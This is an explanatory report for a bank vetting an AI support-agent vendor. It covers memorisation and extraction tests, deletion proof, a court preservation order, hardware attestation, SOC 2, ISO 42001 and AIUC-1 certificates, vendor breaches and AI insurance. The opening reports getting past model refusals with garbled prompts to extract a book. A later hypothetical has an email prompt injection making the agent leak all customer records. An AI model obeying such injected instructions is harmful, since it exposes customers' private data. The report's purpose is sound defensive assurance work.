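The researchers recovered 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without any tricks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 258 attempts with garbled prompts but produced 95.8% of the book. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 attempts and produced 4.0% of the book, refusing to continue after the first chapter. Across the eleven in-copyright books in the study, most attempts recovered 10% or less.

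All four models are now old, and a bank record is very different from a bestseller, which probably appears many times in a training set. A record that appears once is much less likely to be extractable. The result about safeguards is more relevant to the bank, because refusals hid the memorised text from ordinary users but didn't remove it from the model. A tester who asks for a canary once and gets a refusal may therefore be wrong to record a pass.

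### Why deletion is hard to prove

To test deletion, the tester plants a canary, deletes it, waits until the contract's deadline has passed, and looks for it in answers, search results and exports. If the canary turns up, the vendor has broken its promise. Its absence shows only that it no longer appears in those places, because software often hides a record before erasing it, and a tester outside the system can't tell a hidden record from an erased one.

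By then, one customer's question may be in the vendor's database, search index, logs and backups, and in the model supplier's logs. An auditor with inside access can search each of these for the canary and check that the deletion software ran. But the auditor can search only the systems the vendor knows about and discloses.

Even a lawsuit may not settle what a company holds. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In July 2026 they asked the judge to punish the company, which they accused of hiding and destroying evidence, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). A lawyer for some of the publishers said that for two years OpenAI had misrepresented its ability to search its training data and chat logs. OpenAI called the allegations blatantly false. The bank's tester has much less to work with than the publishers,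 who had sworn testimony and a court's powers to help them.

The bank can at least check whether the vendor's promise is possible. OpenAI says it removes business customers' inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days. A vendor that rents from OpenAI on those terms can't truthfully promise the bank that every copy will be gone within a week. OpenAI also makes an exception for data the law requires it to keep, and in 2025 that exception applied on a very large scale.

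### The OpenAI preservation order

The publishers wanted to examine ChatGPT's logs for copies of their articles and worried that OpenAI was deleting evidence. On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Judge Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. Wang had refused a similar request in January but had asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said it would.

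In a letter to the court the next day, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order required it to disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people and to businesses, schools and governments. Wang declined to reconsider, and in June the district judge, Sidney Stein, let the order stand. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein thought it permissible to infer that some users delete chats because they may be using the model to infringe copyright.

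The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not Enterprise or Edu. It also covered companies that build products on OpenAI's models, unless they had a zero-retention agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't store prompts or answers and so had nothing to preserve. If the bank's vendor had rented its model from OpenAI on ordinary terms, OpenAI would have had to keep the conversations of the bank's customers, who had nothing to do with the dispute. The Decoder reported that some companies thought the order might put OpenAI in breach of contract. That would depend on the contract, and the exception for legal duties would weaken such a claim.

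The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to save new chats as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving chats from accounts linked to websites the publishers had identified. OpenAI wrote that only a small legal and security team could access the saved data.

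In January 2026 Stein upheld a separate order by Wang that required OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT logs, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that Wang had considered users' privacy and found three safeguards sufficient: the publishers would get 20 million logs out of tens of billions, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order would govern how the publishers used the logs.

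On 2 November 2026 the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether OpenAI's training was fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Some chats that users deleted in the spring of 2025 have therefore presumably been kept for more than a year past the 30-day limit.

OpenAI might have passed a deletion test in April 2025, but the order would have made that result out of date within weeks. More such orders seem likely. In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan tell AI developers and data-driven businesses to expect them, and advise building controls that can pause deletion by user, region or product. A vendor that follows this advice could stop deleting the bank's data without the bank noticing. The bank can ask for a contract term that requires the vendor to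 tell it when deletion is paused, where the law allows. A vendor that never stores the data gives the bank stronger protection than one with a short deletion deadline.

### Hardware attestation

A promise never to store data is also hard to check from outside. Hardware attestation can provide partial proof. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's operator can't normally read. When the program starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one line. It then signs the fingerprint with a secret key that is unique to the chip and vouched for by the manufacturer.

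Before sending a customer's question, the bank's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version an independent reviewer has read. If the fingerprints match, it encrypts the question so that only the program in the protected area can read it. If the reviewer found that this program passes the question to the model, returns the answer and saves nothing, the bank has evidence about what the software can do with the data, which is more than it gets from a failed search for a canary. Attestation would also help with an order like Wang's, because the vendor would have to install different software to start saving chats. That would change the fingerprint, and the bank's computer would stop sending questions.

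The proof has several limits. A fingerprint identifies the software without showing that it is safe, so someone has to review the code again after every update, which is expensive for an agent that changes every week. The protection also ends when data leaves the secure area. The bank's agent looks up accounts, sends emails and issues refunds, and each of those tools may keep a copy on an ordinary server. Prompt injection also remains possible, because a hijacked agent is still running the software that the reviewer approved.

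The bank also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine. Security researchers have extracted signing keys from such chips more than once. Anyone with such a key could sign the approved fingerprint while running different software.

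## Reading a certificate or test report

The bank's reviewers will rarely watch these tests, so they usually have to work out what each of the vendor's documents shows about the agent they are about to connect to 200,000 customer records. The documents might include a SOC 2 report, an ISO 42001 certificate and, for some newer products, an AIUC-1 certificate. Vendors often display all three logos together, but only AIUC-1 concerns how the agent itself behaves.

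### What SOC 2, ISO 42001 and AIUC-1 cover

A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's assessment of a service company's controls over its information systems. The AICPA sets the criteria, which cover five areas: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Security is compulsory, and the vendor chooses whether to add the others. The confidentiality area includes how the vendor disposes of confidential data, so a report on security alone leaves out much of what the bank wants to know about deletion.

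SOC 2 reports come in two types. For a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also checks whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. For example, the accountant might pick 25 people who left the vendor and check whether it closed their accounts promptly. That is useful to the bank, because a former employee's login could open its customers' records. But the accountant doesn't have to test the agent by asking it for another customer's balance. Zeltser's review *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* places prompt injection and other agent-specific risks outside the scope of SOC 2.

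ISO 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to govern its AI. An auditor checks, for instance, that the vendor assesses the risks of its AI products and makes somebody responsible for them. A vendor could follow all these procedures and still sell an agent that leaks sensitive data if its own risk assessment missed the problem.

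AIUC-1 applies to a particular agent and combines an audit with technical tests.

| | SOC 2 | ISO 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The vendor's general controls | The vendor's management of AI | A particular agent |
| Evidence about data leaks | Who can reach stored data; with confidentiality in scope, how the vendor disposes of it | Whether the vendor has a process for finding and handling the risk | Safeguards against leaks, and results of attempts to get past them |
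| Main gap | How the agent responds to a hostile user or email | Whether any given agent leaks | The vendor's wider systems and staff |
| Period | A past date or period | Usually three years, with yearly checks | One year, with tests at least every three months |
| Who oversees the auditors | The AICPA and state licensing boards | Accreditation bodies | AIUC |

The bank has reason to want more than one of these documents. Zeltser advises buyers who receive an AIUC-1 certificate to check for ISO 42001 as well, because AIUC-1 covers the agent and ISO 42001 covers the management around it. A SOC 2 report adds evidence about the servers, staff accounts and backups that an attacker could use to reach the data without going through the agent.

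### Which system the documents describe

The bank's reviewers should first check that the documents describe the product they are buying. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so each vendor can choose what it calls an agent and which of its products to submit. The vendor also helps decide which tools, data flows and setting the certificate covers. Suppose the vendor's agent was certified when it could only answer questions about branch opening hours, and the vendor later added account lookups and refunds. The certificate would be genuine but would give the bank almost no evidence about the version it is buying.

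A vendor with several agents may have certified only one of them. Schellman, an American audit firm, writes that such companies typically start with the riskiest agent, such as the one with the most sensitive data or the most freedom to act. This order is sensible, but the vendor can advertise the certificate while selling its other agents. KPMG's August 2026 certificate covers aIQ Capture, a platform KPMG developed, but the headline of its announcement presents the certificate as an achievement of the whole firm.

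AIUC's own *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board's consultation of that name, recommends that an assessment cover the whole system in the institution's own environment. This means the model and its version, the instructions, memory, data sources, tools, logins and permissions, other agents it works with, and the points where a human has to approve an action. The bank can compare this list with the scope statement in the vendor's report. Zeltser warns that if the statement names only "the agent", the certificate probably doesn't cover what the buyer will use.

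In a SOC 2 report, the scope is in the system description, which the vendor writes and the accountant checks. Two parts of the report deserve particular attention:

- **Suppliers left out.** The accountant may exclude the vendor's own suppliers, a practice called the carve-out method. If this report excludes the company whose model the vendor rents, it gives no assurance about what that company does with the bank's conversations. The bank would need the supplier's own report.
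- **Controls left to the customer.** The report lists things the vendor expects its customers to do, such as closing the accounts of their own former staff. The accountant's conclusions assume that customers do them.

### What the tester tried and what the auditor read

The AIUC-1 standard is a list of requirements, each with one or more controls that a vendor can use to meet it. Published counts differ because the standard keeps changing. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, an unofficial copy of the January 2026 version, has 49 requirements. A seller's listing on Amazon's AWS marketplace gives 51, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. Aguardic, which sells compliance software, says the count fell from 51 to 49 because the update for the first quarter of 2026 merged some requirements. The number may have changed again, since AIUC updates the standard every quarter, according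 to Sensiba, another audit firm. The bank therefore needs to know which version the auditor used.

Aguardic counts seven requirements on data and privacy, all of them mandatory. In outline, the vendor must:

1. have a policy on how it uses and keeps the data that customers put in;
2. have a policy on who owns the agent's outputs and how the vendor may use them;
3. limit the data the agent collects to what its task and the user's role require;
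4. protect the customer's intellectual property and trade secrets;
5. prevent one customer's data from reaching another;
6. prevent leaks of personal data;
7. prevent outputs that infringe other people's intellectual property.

A written policy can meet the first two requirements. The last concerns the rights of outsiders, so it has little to do with whether the bank's data is safe. The other four are closest to the leak tests a buyer would want, but the evidence for them may still include documents.

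The requirement on cross-customer leaks, for example, has three controls, according to *Prevent cross-customer data exposure*, an unofficial copy of the text on myctrl.tools. The vendor must supply evidence for them every 12 months. One control is a legal document, typically a data processing agreement or terms of service, in which customers consent to the vendor combining their data with other customers' data. It may matter in court, but it doesn't stop a shared search index from returning the wrong company's record. If the report shows that the vendor passed this requirement, the bank's reviewers should ask whether anyone planted a canary in one account and looked for it from another.

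AIUC's own example shows how documents and tests fit together. In it, an agent might issue a refund without permission, as the bank's agent could. The vendor can show its settings for which tools the agent may use, its transaction limits and its records of the agent's actions. It can also require a human to approve sensitive actions. This is all evidence that controls exist. Separately, a tester tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its job. The bank should ask for the results of those attempts.

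A large number of tests can mislead if most of them didn't test for data leaks. The 900-odd tests of aIQ Capture, for example, also covered hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), conversations about high-risk subjects, and content safety, and KPMG's announcement doesn't break the total down. If only 90 of the tests had been attempts to extract data, and all of them had failed, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the leak rate at about 3.3%. If all 900 had been failed attempts to extract data, the bound would be about 0.3%. The bank's reviewers therefore need the number of tests for each route by which data could leave. KPMG's certificate is still useful evidence that someone other than KPMG attacked the platform, but some risk remains. For high-risk systems, AIUC recommends that an assessment's conclusion state its limitations and the remaining risks.

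The reviewers should also find out how much access the tester had. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* observes that AI developers rarely give outsiders the access they need to check proprietary software. A tester with only a chat window could have missed leaks into logs or into messages between agents.

### Who did each part

A certificate may name several organisations that did very different work. Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1, gathers the audit evidence and writes the detailed report, while AIUC runs the technical evaluations and issues the certificate (Schellman, 2026). Schellman's name on the paperwork therefore doesn't show that it tested the agent by attacking it, although it sells such tests as a separate service.

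Other firms have since entered the market. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, a sales page from the British standards and certification company, describes a combination of adversarial testing and structured audit. A buyer who receives a report with BSI's name on it should ask which of the two BSI performed. Sensiba announced a provisional accreditation, so a buyer could also ask whether the auditor's accreditation was provisional or full when it did the work.

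AIUC is also involved before the audit. According to Schellman, the process typically takes four to eight weeks, and AIUC's team starts by looking for gaps between the vendor's practices and the standard, then works with the vendor to close them. This help probably makes the agent safer, but it also means that AIUC tests and certifies systems it helped prepare. AIUC arranges insurance for these systems as well. The vendor chooses the auditor, which may affect how thorough the audit is.

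The bank can check some claims without relying on the vendor's documents. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes security standards, runs a public registry of companies and the assurance they hold. Its *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), for a company that makes AI software for coaching sales staff, includes AIUC-1 and describes it as applying to a specific AI system or product. The bank can use an entry like this to catch a false claim of certification, but it still needs the full report to see which system the auditors examined.

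### Dates, exceptions and retests

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and the vendor must have technical tests done at least every three months to keep it valid, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, a certified maker of customer-service agents. Zeltser recommends asking for evidence from the latest of these tests because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

The retests matter most when the agent has changed. Suppose the bank's vendor earned its certificate in February, replaced the underlying model in June, and offers the agent to the bank in December. The certificate covers the old model. If the vendor kept to the schedule, retests would have taken place in about May, August and November, and only the last two would have tested the new model. The bank should ask for the results of those two, and check that the tester gave the agent the same tools and logins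 it will have at the bank.

Replacing the model is one of many changes that could make a result outdated. AIUC suggests reassessing a system after changes to its instructions, data sources, tools, permissions, memory, monitoring or hosting, or to the number and type of customers it serves. A new kind of attack can also call for reassessment, even if the vendor has changed nothing. AIUC generally prefers to retest only the affected parts if the vendor can show that the rest is unaffected. That is reasonable when a vendor lowers the maximum refund a system can give, but a vendor that replaces the model will find it much harder to show that the rest is unaffected, since almost every leak test depends on how the model responds.

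A SOC 2 Type 2 report describes a period that has already ended. Vendors often cover the months since then with a "bridge letter" saying nothing important has changed. The vendor writes this letter itself, so it isn't independent evidence.

The reviewers should then look for problems the accountant found. A Type 2 report lists each control, how the accountant tested it, and any exceptions, such as two of the 25 former employees still having working logins. The accountant may still give a favourable overall opinion if other controls made up for the failure. A reviewer who reads only the opinion would miss the two open accounts, which might matter more to a bank than to the vendor's other customers.

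For AI systems, AIUC recommends that the evidence include the findings, how serious they were, what the vendor fixed, the results of retesting, and any exceptions with their expiry dates. Results from before the repairs are also useful. First rounds often turn up failures, so a report with none at any stage may mean that the agent was unusually good or that the tests were unusually easy, and the bank can only tell which by looking at the attacks.

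The following checklist puts the questions in the order in which a reviewer could ask them about the bank's agent.

| Question | Useful answer | Answer that leaves a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Which system? | The support agent, its model version, and its access to the database, refund tool and mailbox | "Our AI platform", or a different product |
| Which data and suppliers? | Customer records, logs and the model supplier | The vendor's own servers only |
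| Tested or documented? | The number of leak attempts by each route, with results | A policy, a contract or a picture of a setting |
| Who did what? | The names of the tester, the auditor and the issuer of the certificate | The best-known firm's logo |
| When? | After the last change of model, tools or logins | Before that change |
| What failed? | First-round failures, their severity, the repairs and the retests | "Passed" |
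| What did the latest retest find? | Results from the past three months, for the setup the bank will use | The annual certificate |

A vendor may refuse to share some of this, sometimes with good reason, because a detailed account of an unrepaired flaw would help an attacker. The vendor could instead let the bank's reviewers read the full report under a confidentiality agreement. If it offers only a certificate, the bank can treat anything the certificate leaves out as untested and restrict what the agent can access.

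The buyer also has to repeat the review. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells a buyer's own auditors to check that audits happen periodically, according to how critical the AI service is, and to examine how the buyer assesses its suppliers. For an agent with access to 200,000 people's accounts, it seems proportionate to read each quarterly retest when it arrives.

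### Changes planned for 2027

Buyers may soon receive some of this evidence in one package. On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint assurance certification. Bramwell reports that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The certification is still in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027, according to the AICPA's own magazine, the Journal of Accountancy.

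A combined report would help buyers, who now have to piece together evidence about the vendor's controls and the agent's behaviour. The reviewers would still have to check that both parts describe the same system over the same period. Zeltser had observed that AIUC-1's status as a "standard" rested on AIUC's own authority, whereas accredited bodies certify companies against ISO 42001 and the AICPA governs SOC 2. The AICPA's support through the partnership partly answers this criticism, but it isn't the same as an independent check of the quality of AIUC's tests.

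The AICPA is also revising SOC 2. Umesh reports that the draft criteria add "points of focus" on AI, including prompt manipulation, model monitoring, training data management, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If approved, the criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, though vendors could adopt them earlier. Most SOC 2 reports the bank sees in 2027 will therefore probably follow the current criteria.

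Even under the new criteria, a SOC 2 report may not contain the results of an injection test. Points of focus help an accountant judge whether a vendor meets a criterion, but the vendor doesn't have to satisfy each one. An accountant might accept evidence that the vendor has a filter and reviews its alerts, even if no one has tried to get past the filter.

*AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the AICPA is asking for comments on a second proposal, which would update the rules for writing the system description. The proposal may matter as much to buyers as the AI additions, since they learn from the description which systems the accountant examined.

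### Breaches at vendors with certificates

Several companies that handle data for AI products have had serious security failures while advertising SOC 2 and ISO 27001, the information-security counterpart of ISO 42001. These cases show the kinds of failure that can occur despite an audit. They are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often certified vendors suffer breaches or whether they do better than uncertified vendors.

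Salesloft, an American company, sells sales software that includes Drift, a chat agent for business websites. In August 2025 attackers used access tokens stolen from Drift to copy data from its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which hosts customer records. More than 700 organisations may have been affected. The attackers had entered Salesloft's code repository months earlier and then reached Drift's cloud systems, where they obtained the tokens. Leak tests on the chat agent would probably have missed the weakness, because the attackers didn't need to trick the agent. SOC 2 audits commonly cover access to code and the storage of credentials, so a buyer would have wanted to know whether Salesloft's report covered Drift, which the company had acquired only in 2024.

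Paradox.ai makes McHire, a chat system that McDonald's restaurants use to screen job applicants. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into an old test account whose username and password were both "123456". They found that changing a number in a web request brought up another applicant's chat and contact details. The flaw could have exposed up to 64 million records, although Paradox said the researchers had viewed only a handful and nobody else had got in. An auditor who samples the accounts of current staff can easily miss a forgotten test account. The second flaw is easier to find, since a tester only has to log in as one applicant and request another's record.

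The 2026 incident at LiteLLM began further down the supply chain. LiteLLM is open-source software that passes requests from applications to different language models. In March, attackers published tampered versions that stole passwords and keys from the computers that installed them. Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to help train AI models, confirmed that it was among the companies affected. LiteLLM had advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001 compliance, obtained with help from a startup that was accused of fabricating audit evidence and denied it. Even an honest audit of LiteLLM's controls wouldn't have covered the systems of the companies that installed it. If the bank's vendor uses a component like this, a tampered update could steal the agent's database login. The bank's reviewers should therefore ask how the vendor checks updates before installing them.

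## Working out what an insurance policy pays after a leak

Suppose the bank's support agent passes its tests and goes into service, and a fraudster finds an attack that no tester tried. Hidden instructions in an email make the agent send out the records of all 200,000 customers, along with a confidential product plan that a business customer emailed to the bank. Four kinds of insurance might pay for part of the damage. The bank may have a cyber policy, and the vendor may have a technology errors-and-omissions (E&O) policy, which covers claims that the vendor's products or services were faulty. Both companies probably have general liability insurance, and either might have bought a policy written for AI.

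| Policy | Who receives the money | What triggers payment | Costs it typically covers | Common exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's cyber policy | The bank, or people with claims against it | A leak the bank discovers, or a claim someone makes, during the policy year | Investigation, customer notices, lawyers, compensation, some fines | The value of trade secrets; better security; long-term loss of business |
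| Vendor's E&O policy | The bank, if it has a valid claim against the vendor | A claim that the vendor's work was faulty | The vendor's lawyers; compensation | Guarantees; refunds; repairs; in some policies, AI |
| General liability | People with claims against the policyholder | Injury, property damage and some invasions of privacy | Lawyers; compensation | Disclosure of data; since 2026, generative AI |
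| AI policy | Usually people with claims against the policyholder | A failure the policy names, such as disclosure through an AI system's output | Lawyers; compensation; some regulatory costs | Varies, and insurers rarely publish the wording |

### The bank's cyber policy

The clauses quoted here come from a contract sold by Coalition (2026), which arranges cyber insurance on behalf of Allianz and other insurers. The policyholder, an English town council, published it in full on its website. The council paid £198, including tax, for a year's cover with a limit of £250,000. A bank would need a far higher limit and might get different wording.

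Coalition defines a data breach as "the acquisition, access, theft, or disclosure" of personal information, or of another company's confidential information, in a way the policyholder didn't authorise. This definition doesn't require a break-in, so if the agent had told one customer another's balance, that would probably count too.

It is harder to tell whether a policy covers prompt injection when the policy requires unauthorised access to a computer system, because the fraudster never logged in and the agent used access that the bank had given it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of a question that depends on contested wording. Coalition settles it with an endorsement, a page that amends the standard contract. The endorsement extends cover to security failures "caused by any artificial intelligence technology" and names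 prompt injection.

The bank should also check how its policy defines a "user", according to advice reported in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (CSIS, 2026). If the definition covers only employees and contractors, the insurer might refuse to pay for what an agent did by itself.

Under the Coalition contract, the insurer would pay for experts to find the cause of the leak, lawyers to work out whom the bank must notify, the notices, and up to two years of credit monitoring for the customers affected. If customers sued, it would pay the bank's lawyers and any compensation, including for emotional distress. It would also pay regulators' fines where the law allows companies to insure against them. The bank would need written consent before incurring most of these costs.

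Whether the bank has any cover can depend on timing. The contract applies to incidents that the policyholder discovers, and claims that others make, during the policy year. If the bank found the leak two years later, it would have to rely on the policy it held then, which might have a new AI exclusion.

The amounts below are invented, but they show how the Coalition wording would divide a large loss.

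| The bank's loss | Amount | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation, legal advice, notices and credit monitoring | $2.0 million | Yes |
| Lawyers to defend a lawsuit by customers | $1.5 million | Yes |
| Settlement with those customers | $4.0 million | Yes |
| Profit lost in the first months after the news | $0.6 million | Yes |
| Profit lost after that | $2.4 million | No |
| A safer replacement for the agent | $0.5 million | No |

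The losses total $11 million, of which $8.1 million is of a kind the policy covers. With a single limit of $5 million, and ignoring the deductible, the insurer pays $5 million and the bank bears the other $6 million. Coalition treats claims with a common cause as one claim, so the limit applies to all 200,000 customers' claims together. The bank's legal fees also count towards the limit, which leaves less for the settlement.

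Another endorsement in the council's contract sets a separate limit for breach response costs, the first row of the table. If the bank had the same endorsement, the insurer would pay the $2 million of breach response costs under that limit and another $5 million towards the rest. The bank would then bear $4 million instead of $6 million.

### The vendor's errors-and-omissions policy

The bank may try to recover its remaining loss from the vendor, who may then claim on its E&O policy. The same Coalition contract contains wording for this cover, although the council didn't buy it. The cover applies to claims over an "error, omission, misstatement, neglect, or unintentional breach of duty or written contract" in technology services, and to products that fail to perform as intended. An agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email seems to fit either description.

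Before the insurer pays, the bank has to win its claim against the vendor or reach a settlement that the insurer accepts. Even then, the policy doesn't cover some of the bank's losses. Coalition doesn't pay to refund the vendor's fees or repair the product.

The E&O cover also excludes breaches of guarantees, unless the vendor promised no more than its industry's normal skill and care. Suppose the vendor had guaranteed that the agent would never disclose customer records to outsiders. The bank would probably have to show that the vendor was careless, although it presumably asked for the guarantee to avoid having to prove that. Armilla's *AI Insurance*, a sales page from a company that arranges AI cover, warns that many promises about AI performance fall under exclusions of this kind. Armilla profits from the warning, but the Coalition wording supports it. The cyber part of the same contract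 does cover contractual duties to keep personal information confidential, so the bank should check that its vendor has both parts.

The bank can also require the vendor to add the bank to the policy as an "additional insured". Coalition would then cover the bank's liability to its customers arising from the vendor's acts, and the bank could still claim against the vendor. This status doesn't cover the bank's own costs of notifying customers.

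Two features of these policies matter especially with a small vendor:

- **One limit for all buyers.** A flaw that exposes the bank's data may also expose data from the vendor's other customers. Coalition would treat the resulting claims as a single event. If 40 companies shared a $5 million limit equally, each would receive $125,000.
- **Cover that ends with the policy.** If the vendor goes out of business and its policy lapses before the bank makes a claim, the insurer may owe nothing. Coalition lets a policyholder buy extra time to report claims, at prices from one year's premium for one year to two and a half years' premium for five. A failing vendor may not spend the money.

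### How liability caps shrink the vendor's insurance

Many technology contracts cap what the vendor must pay if something goes wrong. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event, and that other model developers offer similar terms.

If the bank pays its vendor $120,000 a year under such a cap, it can recover at most $120,000 for an $11 million loss. The vendor's $5 million E&O policy doesn't raise that limit, because the insurer pays only what the vendor owes. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise $5 million of insurance even though the bank can recover almost none of it. The cap doesn't bind the bank's customers, who never signed the contract, but they would need their own legal grounds for suing the vendor.

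The amount the vendor can recover from its own supplier is capped in the same way. If the vendor rents its model from OpenAI for $60,000 a year and the model contributed to the leak, the vendor can recover no more than $60,000. OpenAI and other large developers promise to protect customers against claims that their models infringed someone's intellectual property, but that promise doesn't cover leaked bank records.

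The cap also limits what the bank's cyber insurer can recover. After paying a claim, an insurer normally takes over the policyholder's right to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, and here that right is worth at most $120,000. Coalition lets a policyholder waive this right in a written contract before the event, but not afterwards without consent.

The bank can negotiate a higher cap for data leaks, ideally one that matches the vendor's insurance limit. A small vendor that wants a bank as a customer may agree. CSIS reports that even large companies have little leverage over the few developers of the most advanced models, and often accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers.

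### General liability and the AI exclusions

General liability insurance covers accidents such as a visitor's fall in a bank branch. The standard American policy also covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes publishing material that violates someone's privacy, so companies have sometimes claimed under it after data leaks. Insurers have been restricting such claims for years, and since 2014 they have been able to add a standard exclusion for the disclosure of confidential or personal information.

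In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, added optional exclusions for generative AI. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big I, explains that the main one, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. The exclusion's definition of generative AI includes any model that learns from data and can create content or responses, so the bank's agent would qualify. The exclusion may apply even when AI was only one of several causes, according to Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*.

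Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* reported in July 2026 that the number of insurers using Verisk's AI exclusions might not be known until policies came up for renewal. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at Verisk, said insurers had shown strong interest, but that any new exclusion attracts a lot of interest.

Some insurers have written their own exclusions. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. One filing, by W. R. Berkley, bars claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, the insurer could refuse to pay merely because the person suing alleges that AI was used.

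These figures probably overstate how much cover has disappeared so far. Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* points out that insurers often file broader language than they intend to use soon, and AIG has said it doesn't currently plan to use its exclusion. But an insurer with an approved exclusion can add it to a policy at the next renewal, perhaps with little warning. Some insurers don't exclude losses that involve AI but set a sublimit, which is a lower maximum payout for those losses.

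For the bank, an AI exclusion in its general liability policy may change little, since that policy was already unlikely to pay for a data leak. CSIS, drawing on an industry analysis, reports that standalone cyber policies still cover privacy and security breaches that involve AI. An exclusion in the vendor's E&O policy would be much worse, because a vendor whose only product is an AI agent would have almost no cover for its main business. Leung and colleagues list Berkley's exclusion as applying to E&O policies, among others. Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, so more may follow.

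### Policies written for AI

A few companies now sell policies that name AI failures as covered losses. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found eight products advertised as covering the disclosure of sensitive information. They counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, even if they hadn't seen the contract, so they warn that their count reflects what sellers advertise rather than what an insurer would pay.

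AIUC was advertising cover for losses of up to $50 million when it launched in 2025, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. The cover might apply if an AI sales agent accidentally exposes customers' personal information, an example given by Fortune (2025). When ElevenLabs announced its AIUC policy in February 2026, it didn't give the limit, the deductible or the exclusions, so a buyer can't assume that the policy would pay up to $50 million.

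TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), an online summary of an interview with Kvist, lists data leakage among the risks covered. It also reports that vendors choose the three to five risks they most want to insure. If that is how the policies work, a buyer has to check that its vendor chose data leakage.

Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* offers cover for claims and regulatory investigations over unintended disclosures through a model's output, and for claims that an output revealed a trade secret. The limit is up to $25 million per policyholder but only $5 million per model, so a vendor that sells one agent built on one model may have only $5 million of cover. Armilla calls its leak cover "non-breach", which suggests that it leaves hacking to cyber insurance. The bank would want to know in advance whether Armilla treats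 prompt injection as hacking.

Insurers can also disagree about which policy pays first when several apply. Armilla (2026) says its cover pays before traditional policies. Coalition pays breach response costs first, but most of its other cover pays only after any other valid insurance. Those two policies would work well together, but if two policies were both written to pay second, the bank could be left waiting while the insurers argue.

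Google Cloud added Beazley and Chubb to an insurance programme it had started with Munich Re. Its customers can buy cyber policies from these insurers on special terms. Chubb advertises explicit AI cover as part of the programme. HSB, a Munich Re subsidiary that serves smaller businesses, covers privacy incidents that arise from the use of Google's services, as well as losses from the use of AI. To qualify, an HSB customer must run a security report on its Google Cloud setup and share it. The bank could use the programme only if it were a Google Cloud customer, and it would still have to check whether the terms cover an agent built by another company.

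That last question also matters with other insurers. CSIS describes an AI endorsement from AXA XL that covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not companies that use someone else's service. The bank's vendor rents its model, and the bank rents the agent, so such an endorsement might cover neither of them.

### Performance warranties

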